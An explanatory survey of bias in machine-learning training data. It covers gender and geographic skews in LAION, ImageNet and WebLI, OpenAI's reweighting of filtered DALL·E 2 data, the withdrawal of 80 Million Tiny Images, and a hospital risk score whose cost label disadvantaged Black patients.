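Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested how closely models follow the imbalances in their training pictures. They used software to find people in nearly all of LAION-400M and label their apparent gender and ethnicity. Of the almost 200 million people it found, the software labelled 42% as men and 35% as women, and most of the rest were unclear.

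They then took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", and calculated the proportion of women in the pictures whose captions used each word. Depending on the test pictures, these proportions explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated each word with women. They also explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of each role, though this result is less direct because Stable Diffusion had trained on parts of LAION-5B.

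Some groups were also overrepresented in pictures with crime-related captions. Among pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words about crime, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high. Girrbach and colleagues could not establish whether the models had learned the ethnic associations, because too few pictures showed people who were not white.

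Some of this imbalance already exists in the world, since most sailors and most people arrested are men. Newspapers then choose which arrests to illustrate, and CLIP filtering determines which of those pictures stay in the dataset. Researchers can isolate a filter's effect only by training one model with it and one without.

### How OpenAI reweighted the data for DALL·E 2

While preparing DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022, OpenAI trained classifiers to filter violent and sexual pictures out of several hundred million captioned images. It set strict thresholds because it reasoned that training a model on more material later would be easier than removing what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules.

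To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings. The version trained on filtered data produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original pictures showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased against pictures of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same two reasons for a later model.

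If the two words had started out equally common, those losses would lower the share of "woman" only from 50% to 48%. That seems too small a change to turn a mixed set of chief executives into an almost entirely male one. Perhaps the filters removed a much larger share of the pictures showing women in offices, or the model exaggerated a small difference. OpenAI did not publish counts for this prompt.

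The company corrected the skew by reweighting, which means making some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full dataset or the filtered one, drawing equally from both. The weight of a picture is

$$w = \frac{P(\text{full} \mid \text{picture})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{picture})}$$

Suppose the full dataset has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter removes 200 pictures of women and 50 of men. Pictures of women make up 50% of the full dataset and 45.7% of the filtered one. If the classifier can tell only whether a picture shows a woman or a man, the weight for women is 50/45.7, or 1.09, and the weight for men is 50/54.3, or 0.92.

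| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the filter | 800 | 950 |
| Weight of each picture | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Weighted total | 875 | 875 |

During training, the program multiplies the penalty for errors on each picture by that picture's weight, so each picture of a woman counts as 1.09 pictures. In OpenAI's data, reweighting brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original levels. A GLIDE model retrained with the weights behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data on the prompts that had gone wrong.

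OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak, because a powerful one could have learned the filter's exact rule and given large weights to whatever most resembled the banned pictures. A weak classifier corrects only broad categories, so it does little to correct the weight of a small group that it fails to recognise. Giving extra weight to the remaining pictures also cannot bring back lost content, as is the case with news sites that refuse crawlers.

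OpenAI aimed only to undo the change its own filter had made. The unfiltered model already drew more male executives than female ones, and the company left that imbalance for later work. The case is unusually clear because OpenAI could measure how much the filtered dataset differed from the same dataset without the filter. To measure how far it was from the right proportion of female executives, OpenAI would first have had to decide what that proportion was.

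### What ten times more data changed

Filtering by language is one of the most common ways to shrink an image dataset. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested its effect using WebLI, Google's private collection of captioned web pictures. They trained three models only on pictures with English captions and three on pictures from the whole web, with non-English captions translated into English. Every training run used the same number of examples, 10 billion.

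| Test | English captions only | Whole web, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects around the world | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Famous landmarks | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Guessing the country of a photograph | 23.2% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet, a standard set of object categories | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Choosing the right caption for a picture | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. Its accuracy on household objects was 29.9% for pictures from the poorest group of households and 62.4% for those from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on web data in all languages, instead of only English, narrowed the gap to 27.4 points.

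Models trained on the English-only data did better on the last two tests, which use mostly Western pictures. Many developers judge datasets chiefly by such tests, so they would have concluded that the language filter was an improvement. Pouget and colleagues found that mixing the two kinds of data avoided most of this trade-off. With five parts English data to one part from the whole web, landmark accuracy rose to 46.4% while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.3%.

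Despite the title, even the whole-web data had been filtered for sensitive and personal material. It also kept its advantage after a quality filter, which Pouget and colleagues had trained on worldwide data, removed about 60% of the pairs. Lighter filtering therefore does not require accepting every mismatched caption.

That study changed the mix of data and kept the amount of training fixed. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, also kept the amount of training fixed but changed the number of different pictures. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as the largest dataset previously reported, and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from them. They didn't filter for quality or language. Each model trained on 100 billion examples, so the model given the 10-billion sample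 went through each pair ten times. Because the smaller datasets were random samples of the largest, all three had the same selection bias, which makes this a much cleaner test of size than the comparison between the two LAION datasets.

Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on the standard, mostly Western tests. The largest model's error rate on ImageNet fell from 25.6% to 24.9%, and results on some other tests got slightly worse. The gain was significant on tests of cultural coverage. A medium-sized model's accuracy at guessing where pictures of household objects came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Performance also improved more for languages that are rare on the web than for common ones.

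This is good evidence that more data helps. Telugu, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, accounts for 0.036% of the pairs, or 3.6 million in the 10-billion sample and 36 million in the full dataset. This fits the formula from Rolf and colleagues, in which more examples help a group even if its share stays the same. The benefit depends on the rare pictures being on the web and on nobody filtering them out first. When Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs, the resulting model did well on Western tests and worse on cultural ones. A filter they trained on multilingual data caused similar losses.

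More data did not help where the problem was imbalance in the data. The largest model matched random pictures with the word "male" rather than "female" 85.0% of the time when trained on 10 billion pairs, and 86.6% when trained on 100 billion. Its associations between gender and jobs, such as "secretary" and "manager", did not weaken either. The paper also reports that more data reduced differences in accuracy between groups. Its figures support this for world regions, where the gap shrank at all three model sizes. They show no consistent reduction for household income, where the gap fell by about one point in the smallest and largest models but rose by 0.6 points in the middle one.

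Wang and colleagues also changed the proportions directly. They took seven languages that together made up 0.8% of the pairs and raised each to 1% of the training data, which for Maori meant using its pairs about a thousand times as often. The models improved markedly on those languages and became slightly worse on the common ones. This required no new pictures, but the researchers had to decide how much weight to give each language.

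## ImageNet: categories and labels for people

LAION's builders took their labels from captions that website owners had already written. ImageNet, the dataset behind much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s, had a fixed list of categories. Its makers paid online workers to decide which pictures belonged in each. About one picture in twelve was in a category for people, such as "nurse", "Zen Buddhist" or "loser".

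The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009. It grew to 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories. An annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories. Many researchers date the current AI boom to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the contest by a wide margin.

### From dictionary entry to labelled picture

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how the original ImageNet team, two of whom co-wrote the paper, built the dataset. To avoid having to invent a list of categories, the team took them from WordNet, a Princeton database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. But WordNet records how people use words, so it includes insults. The team removed categories whose definitions carried a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but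 missed many other insults. It also kept categories like "debtor", which describe something that a photo can't show.

The team then collected candidate pictures from several search engines, adding related search terms and translations to get more variety. Search engines tend to put the most distinctive pictures first, so a search for "Bahamian" returns people in traditional costume, even though nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that a person is Bahamian. The later steps could only choose among such results.

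Only about 10% of search results fitted the search term, so the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a category's name and definition with a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that fitted. The team added a picture to the dataset when enough workers agreed that it fitted, and required more agreement for categories that were harder to judge.

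Agreement among workers is poor evidence that a picture shows a philanthropist, though it is good evidence that one shows a Burmese cat. Suppose workers have no idea what a philanthropist looks like, and each says yes to one picture in five at random. If a picture needs four votes out of four, 0.2⁴ of the pictures will pass, or 0.16%, so about 16 of 10,000 candidates will be labelled philanthropists. A stricter rule would make the category smaller without making it more accurate, and a larger search would only add more pictures accepted at random. Real workers also share stereotypes. If they all imagine philanthropists as elderly men in good suits, they will readily agree on pictures of such men, and those pictures will fill the category.

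### Reading character from a photograph

The best-known criticism of these categories is *Excavating AI*, published in September 2019 by the artist Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford, who had co-written the critique of big data discussed earlier. *Excavating AI* describes a picture of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" were separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. Workers sorted an average of 50 pictures a minute, which left little more than a second for each. Crawford and Paglen compare the practice to physiognomy, the discredited idea that facial features reveal a person's character.

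The labels fail in different ways. A picture of a trumpeter usually contains a trumpet, so workers have some evidence, although the person may have borrowed it. Hiring more careful workers would help with this label. Whether someone is an epidemiologist is a matter of fact, but the picture doesn't show it. "Loser" is a value judgement with no fact behind it, so its label bias can't be measured, and more careful workers wouldn't help.

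Crawford and Paglen also built ImageNet Roulette, a website that gave any photograph a label from ImageNet's categories for people. Many visitors received insulting labels. The pair had trained its model only on those categories, so the site showed what the labels contained, as intended, but gave little indication of how ordinary recognition software behaved.

Crawford and Paglen also argue that training data cannot be built from a neutral position, and that labelling images is a form of politics. Their examples are more persuasive than this general claim. They themselves say that "apple" seems a fairly uncontroversial category, and a dataset builder needs to know what separates it from "loser". The essay also does not estimate how many of the labels are bad.

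### The ImageNet team's own review

Yang and colleagues went through every ImageNet category for people and produced a count. They started in autumn 2018, about a year before *Excavating AI* appeared.

| | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All categories for people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

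Twelve graduate students from four countries, all in the researchers' department, decided which categories were safe. They could mark a category as offensive, which covered slurs and profanity, or as sensitive, which covered labels that might offend when misapplied, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. Their instructions were to reject a category if they could think of any reason why including it would be bad. This rule treats wrongly keeping a category as far worse than wrongly removing one.

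Deleting this category is easier to defend than C4's blocklist, which removed people's own writing about being gay along with pornography. The category contained pictures of strangers whom a search engine and some hurried workers took to be gay, so deleting it loses very little information. But the students' standard was hard to apply consistently. Their instructions gave "Woman" as an example of a sensitive category, yet "daughter" and "sister" were both classed as safe. Yang and colleagues report no measure of how often the students agreed.

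For the second test they borrowed a measure from psychology called imageability, the ease with which a word brings an image to mind. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated each of the 1,239 safe categories from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy), with an average of 8.8 ratings per category. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in words for which they had already fixed the answer as 1 or 5, and discarded everyone whose error on those *n* words was 2 or more:

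$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum(\text{rating} - \text{answer})^2}$$

Someone who chose 3 every time would have an error of exactly 2 and be excluded. But the fixed answers, that a weather forecaster is very easy to picture and a delegate very hard, were also judgements.

After examining the results, Yang and colleagues set the cutoff at an average of 4, which kept "cashier" (4.20) and removed "bookworm" (3.77). They acknowledge that the measure has faults. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, probably because workers with daughters thought of their own, although nothing in a picture distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Unfamiliar words scored low whatever they described. "Cotter", an old word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. The researchers also doubted whether "Queen of England", which passed both tests, should be a category at all.

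A model can learn categories of people with nothing visible in common, so the lack of a shared appearance does not make these categories harmless. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of the safe categories. It chose the right category for 63.8% of test pictures from the easily pictured categories and 53.0% from the others, when guessing would have given 0.7%. The correlation between a category's imageability and the network's accuracy was only 0.23. Accuracy reached 89% for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because the search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts and the workers had accepted them. The test pictures came from the same searches and votes as the training pictures, so a model can score highly by reproducing the labels, whether or not they are true.

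According to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen applauded the team's plan to remove pictures as a "first step", but were less sure that a technical change would solve the deeper problems. The ImageNet team released a version without the rejected categories in 2021. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) examined the 158 categories that were left. They included "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking, and "sleeper", which contained pictures of people taken without their knowledge on trains and in bed. The dataset still held 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories because they also had another label. A few of these were now in a worse category, such as pictures of a "cover girl" that were in "G-string".

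Luccioni and Crawford also surveyed 65 models in a popular library of image software that were trained on some version of the full dataset. Twenty of these models came out after the cleaned version was released, but only one used it. Most of the others came from organisations with their own copies of the older data.

### Pictures from a few countries

Removing categories does not change which pictures fill the remaining ones. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to work out where ImageNet's pictures came from. Of the pictures they could place, about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, although India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people. In Open Images, a Google dataset, the American share was 32%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers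 could place only about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and a smaller share of ImageNet's, but the unplaced pictures would have to follow a very odd pattern to remove a gap of this size.

To see whether the skew affected recognition, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures of various categories from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet was much less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in the standard test set, and often classified them as chain-mail armour. When the researchers checked which parts of the picture had influenced the model most, they found the face highlighted every time, although the embroidered clothes seem a more obvious reason for the error.

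In a further test with a model trained on Open Images, photographs of American and Australian bridegrooms got consistently high scores, while those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread across the range. Shankar and colleagues published these results as distributions of scores rather than as an accuracy rate for each country. They used an image classifier to help find the pictures, and it probably missed the bridegrooms that are hardest for software to recognise. If so, the real gap is larger.

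Better models at first widened such gaps. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that advances on ImageNet had raised scores on standard tests 2.5 times as much as scores on pictures from around the world. It also found that the best models of the time had nearly tripled the disparities between regions. A gap can grow even when accuracy improves in every region. If accuracy rises from 60% to 85% on European pictures and from 55% to 70% on African ones, the gap triples from 5 points to 15.

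Researchers often use Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of toothbrushes, stoves and other everyday household objects, to compare the same object across countries. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes it as 38,479 images from households in 63 countries, with monthly incomes between about $27 and $19,671. Each image is linked to an income, so researchers can check whether a model does worse on a poor family's toothbrush than on a rich family's. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) cites earlier work in which CLIP, the model LAION used as a filter, performed worse as income fell.

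The newest models' performance is much less clear, because recent tests mostly measure other abilities. *Where on Earth?* (2025) asked models to work out where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, did best, with an average accuracy of 56%, and models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. But some places are harder to identify, for people as well as models. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) points out that researchers have paid far less attention to geographic bias in video generation models than in language models. *Seeing Is Locating* (November 2026) listed lower accuracy on images from lower-income regions as a known problem of models that combine vision and language, but it was citing earlier research.

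### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Workers looked at the pictures in ImageNet, whereas the 2008 dataset that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe in *80 million tiny images* used the word that a search engine had returned each picture for as its label. The dataset contains 79,302,017 pictures from the internet, "loosely labeled" with 75,062 nouns from WordNet. The makers shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which people can still recognise a surprising amount.

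Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, audited the labels twelve years later and found slurs among them. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with a racist slur for Black people, and other categories included "child molester" and "rape suspect". By then, more than 1,700 papers had cited the dataset. Robitzki reported in Futurism that Torralba, who co-created the dataset, told The Register the team should have screened the images by hand.

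The makers withdrew the dataset for good within days of the audit becoming public. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), they explained that there were too many pictures to inspect and that the pictures were so small that people could not always tell what they showed. Even a complete manual check, they wrote, "will not guarantee that offensive images can be completely removed".

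The argument is convincing for the pictures but not for the labels. At ten seconds a word, one person could read all 75,062 nouns in about 210 hours, or five working weeks. Checking 79 million pictures at the ImageNet workers' rate of 50 a minute would take about 26,000 hours, or 13 working years, and the checker might still misunderstand what was in them. Deleting the offensive categories was therefore feasible, and Prabhu and Birhane had recommended it, but it would have left an unknown number of abusive pictures under inoffensive words.

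The withdrawal also had limited reach. The makers asked people to delete their copies but could not force them to. Other datasets had drawn on WordNet in the same way, and Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of ImageNet's 1,593 rejected categories in a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. Crawford and Paglen object to deleting datasets because models trained on them stay in use, and once the data are gone, outsiders can no longer trace the source of a model's faults.

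### Whether to classify people at all

A simple reply to much of this criticism is that most research never used ImageNet's labels for people. Crawford and Paglen say that the 1,000-category subset left out the "person" branch. That is nearly right, since Yang and colleagues count only three "person" categories in the subset (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). A model trained on the subset could mistake a bridegroom from Hyderabad for chain mail, but it could not label him a "loser" because the subset did not include that category.

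The reply is weaker for models trained on the full dataset, such as the 65 that Luccioni and Crawford surveyed. Developers usually replace a model's list of categories before they reuse it for another purpose, so the insults would not appear in its output. The survey did not test whether the labels affect the model in some other way.

The reply also doesn't help people who appear in other categories, beside a dog or on a beach. Luccioni and Crawford cite a count of 562,626 faces in the subset's 1.43 million pictures, 17% of which show at least one face. Prabhu and Birhane found 62 pornographic or voyeuristic pictures in categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt", including some taken up women's skirts. They report that they could easily identify many of the women, including teachers and doctors, with a commercial face-search engine. The ImageNet team has since released a version of the subset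 with blurred faces, which reduces models' accuracy only slightly. Blurring protects people from a face search and is about the easiest remedy anyone has proposed, but it doesn't change the labels or the mix of countries.

Yang and colleagues wanted to correct the mix of people within each category. They had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 pictures from 139 of the remaining categories. On average, only 6.2% of a category's pictures showed someone with dark skin, and the categories with high shares mostly matched stereotypes, such as "rapper" at 66.4%. The share for "first lady" was 51.9%, because Michelle Obama was First Lady when the pictures were collected.

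Yang and colleagues proposed a tool that would remove pictures from the larger groups in a category until it reached the balance the user asked for. Suppose a category has 900 pictures of men and 100 of women. The tool first withholds a tenth of the women's pictures, so that nobody can work out from what is missing how the workers labelled a particular person. A user who wants equal numbers then gets 90 of each, and one who wants women to make up a quarter, perhaps to match a census, gets 90 women and 270 men. Most of the pictures are lost in both cases. Yang and colleagues leave the choice of balance to the user, and it is a value judgement of the same kind as choosing the right proportion of female executives.

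The tool also requires someone to guess strangers' gender and skin colour. Yang and colleagues decided not to publish these guesses, because a wrong one could distress the person in the picture. Luccioni and Crawford object to the guessing itself. They think identity depends on a person's relationships and self-understanding, so inferring it from a photograph is a "category error". They ask why a person hanging up laundry should be labelled a "washerwoman", and want researchers to build datasets without assigning categories to people.

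However, people who look for unfair treatment usually need the categories too. Prabhu and Birhane call software that classifies gender from appearance "scientifically flawed", yet they used it to estimate that the 1,000-category subset shows 73,746 men and 26,840 women. Yang and colleagues concede that because they withheld their labels, others can't check whether a model makes more errors on dark-skinned people. Refusing to classify people avoids insulting them, but it also prevents researchers from finding out whether a pedestrian detector overlooks some of them.

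Some of the disagreement goes away if a label describes the scene rather than the person's nature. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the label "basketball player" with one for a person interacting with a basketball, which a worker can verify by looking. For audits, researchers can ask people about themselves. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose participants agreed to take part, were paid, and stated their own age and gender. Prabhu and Birhane also favour paying people for pictures, but they worry that only rich organisations could afford it and that mostly poor people would volunteer.

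These remedies all depend on a list of categories that somebody can edit, which captioned collections such as LAION don't have. A model trained on them can learn "snob" from whatever pictures people have posted with that word. To prevent this, a builder would have to filter the captions, with the same risk of removing too much as with C4's blocklist.

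## A hospital risk score: predicting cost in place of illness

A proxy label is an easily obtained stand-in for the quantity of interest, as a score for "educational value" is for a web page's usefulness in training. A medical bill is easy to check, whereas nobody can check whether ImageNet's label "loser" fits a photograph, but even a correct bill is a bad label if the model's users care about something other than money. The best-documented case of a harmful proxy label comes from a commercial algorithm that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care.

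The algorithm is part of Impact Pro, a product made by Optum, a subsidiary of the health company UnitedHealth Group. Hospitals use it to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

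Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the patients' later bills and medical records, which outsiders seldom see together. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

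At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings, which depend less on how doctors record diagnoses, also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes than white patients with equal scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from earlier research that the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

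Black patients made up 17.7% of the top 3%. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) oversimplified this result by reporting 46.5% as the share an unbiased algorithm would select. The simulation never moved sick white patients from below the cut-off to above it, and it used illnesses from the year the algorithm was meant to predict. A real algorithm would have to forecast those illnesses, and the algorithms that Obermeyer and colleagues later trained changed the Black share by less.

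### Why an accurate prediction of cost was biased

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did this about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. If *R* is the score, *C* the later cost and *H* the number of chronic conditions, the study found that

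$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{white}], \quad \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Both can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors all contribute, but their data cannot separate these causes.

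Suppose Carol, who is white, and Joan, who is Black, have the same four chronic conditions. Carol sees a specialist for each, and her care costs $2,000 per condition, or $8,000 a year. Joan works shifts without sick pay, lives two bus rides from the clinic and misses appointments. Her care costs $1,600 per condition, or $6,400 a year. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $7,500, Carol gets a nurse, but Joan would need a fifth condition to qualify.

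Suppose the developer estimates Joan's cost by averaging the bills of 100 patients like her, and the bills have a standard deviation of $10,000. The average will typically be off by $10,000/√100, or $1,000, so about one time in seven it will exceed $7,500 and Joan will get in by luck. With a million such patients, the typical error is $10, and she has no chance. The extra records make the estimate of her cost almost perfect, but they contain no information about the care she needed and did not get. This problem is label bias, not the shortage of similar patients that people usually suspect when a model works poorly for a minority.

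More information about each patient may not help either. The algorithm did not use race, but Joan's claims already reflect the care she missed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found, on several other datasets, that biased labels did more harm when the other inputs revealed which group a person belonged to. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) used data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to test how well cost-predicting models identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. They found that leaving out some inputs could make the selection both more accurate and fairer. An input such as past spending improves a cost forecast partly by revealing who has good access to care, and that part of the improvement makes the forecast a worse guide to illness.

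### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They tested each model on patients who were not in its training data. The table shows the share of each outcome that occurred among the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

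| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but performance differed only modestly. The Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A developer who compared only the models' predictive accuracy could easily have thought the choice of label unimportant.

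The company repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer's team, the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The measure counted chronic conditions, so it favored a label that included health. Even so, the company removed most of this gap without collecting data on new patients or using race as an input.

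Checking a label does not always require millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a different measure of bias to the same three labels, using data from only 1,024 patients. It found a racial difference when the label was total cost, but none when it was active chronic conditions.

### The case for predicting cost

UnitedHealth Group responded that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do," according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Obermeyer and colleagues agree that the choice to predict cost seemed reasonable. Insurance claims record costs for every patient in the same unit, whereas health has no single measure. The hospitals also bore some of the financial risk of their patients' care under their contracts, so they had a reason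 to look for expensive patients.

Some users need to predict cost itself. An insurer, for example, needs to forecast next year's bills to set aside money for them. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) predicts one-year costs to improve on the score that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, uses to adjust payments for more than 65 million people. But payments based on past spending may be too low for people who have been getting too little care.

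The financial argument for predicting total cost is weaker when the score is used to choose whom to help. A patient with haemophilia may need very expensive drugs, and care management can't make them cheaper. It mainly prevents crises that put people in hospital, and the model trained on avoidable cost captured more of that spending than the model trained on total cost. Its top group was also 21.0% Black, compared with 14.1% for the total-cost model. Even the model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much avoidable spending as the total-cost model. An insurer that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies would therefore have had little reason to prefer total cost.

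Optum also called the study's conclusion "misleading", because doctors' expertise is meant to matter more than the score. Doctors had the final say on many patients, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the skew.

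A more substantial objection comes from tests of a rival product that also predicts cost. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested their own firm's models on 135,247 Black Medicare patients and the same number of white patients of similar ages. Among patients in the top 3% of one model's scores, white patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients averaged 21.5. Rode and Leida think the models avoided bias partly because past costs were not an input, which fits the finding that fewer inputs can help.

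But their data may not have contained the spending gap that caused the bias elsewhere. Black patients in the sample averaged 9.4 recorded conditions and $978 in monthly costs, compared with 9.3 conditions and $915 for white patients, so insurers spent slightly more per recorded condition on the Black patients. The test shows that a cost label can be harmless in some populations, but not that leaving out past costs would have fixed Optum's algorithm. Rode and Leida also acknowledge that they could not count undiagnosed conditions.

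### Diagnoses are proxy labels too

Undiagnosed illness is also a problem if we replace cost with a count of diagnoses. Joan may have a kidney disease that her doctors have never tested for. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how much the records leave out. They studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested all participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor had asked for a test. They then checked whether people with results in the disease range had a diagnosis or a relevant prescription in their medical records.

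| Condition | No earlier record | Of these, recorded within five years | Fewer cases found when training on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

The last column compares two models, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on the blood tests. Each model selected 10% of the people without a record to be tested. The model trained on diagnoses found about a quarter fewer cases because it had partly learned who gets diagnosed.

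Diagnosis labels may miss poor and minority patients more or less often than others, so a developer cannot assume which way the labels are biased. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) found that records in the United States missed diabetes more often in minority patients. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, but especially that of Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it used race as an input. Jeong and colleagues found the reverse for anaemia in Britain. Doctors recorded it within five years 11 percentage points more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived, and 14 points more often in non-white participants than in white ones.

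A blood test isn't a perfect label either. A single abnormal result may be temporary, and doctors may reasonably decide that a borderline result doesn't need a diagnosis. Training the model on the blood test for diabetes raised the share of undiagnosed cases it found among non-white people from 32% to 89%. But Jeong and colleagues note that the test may read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so some of the additional people it found may not have diabetes.

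These problems weaken the claim that illness is the correct label, but they do little to justify using total cost instead. In the Optum case, both the laboratory results and the diagnoses showed a racial gap. The deeper problem is that hospitals want to find the patients who will benefit most from extra care and, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Someone with six untreatable conditions may benefit less than someone with two that are getting worse but can still be treated.

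### Choosing a label now

Some newer work states the value judgement openly. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) scores the benefit of extra care from a patient's number of chronic illnesses, *h*, and avoidable costs, *s*, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$b = 0.5h + 0.5s$$

Suppose one patient has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.2, and another has *h* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.7. With equal weights, the second patient ranks higher, with a score of 0.45 against 0.40. If illness counts for 60% of the score, the first ranks higher, with 0.44 against 0.40. Collecting more records would not determine which weights to use, just as it would not determine where to set a filter's threshold.

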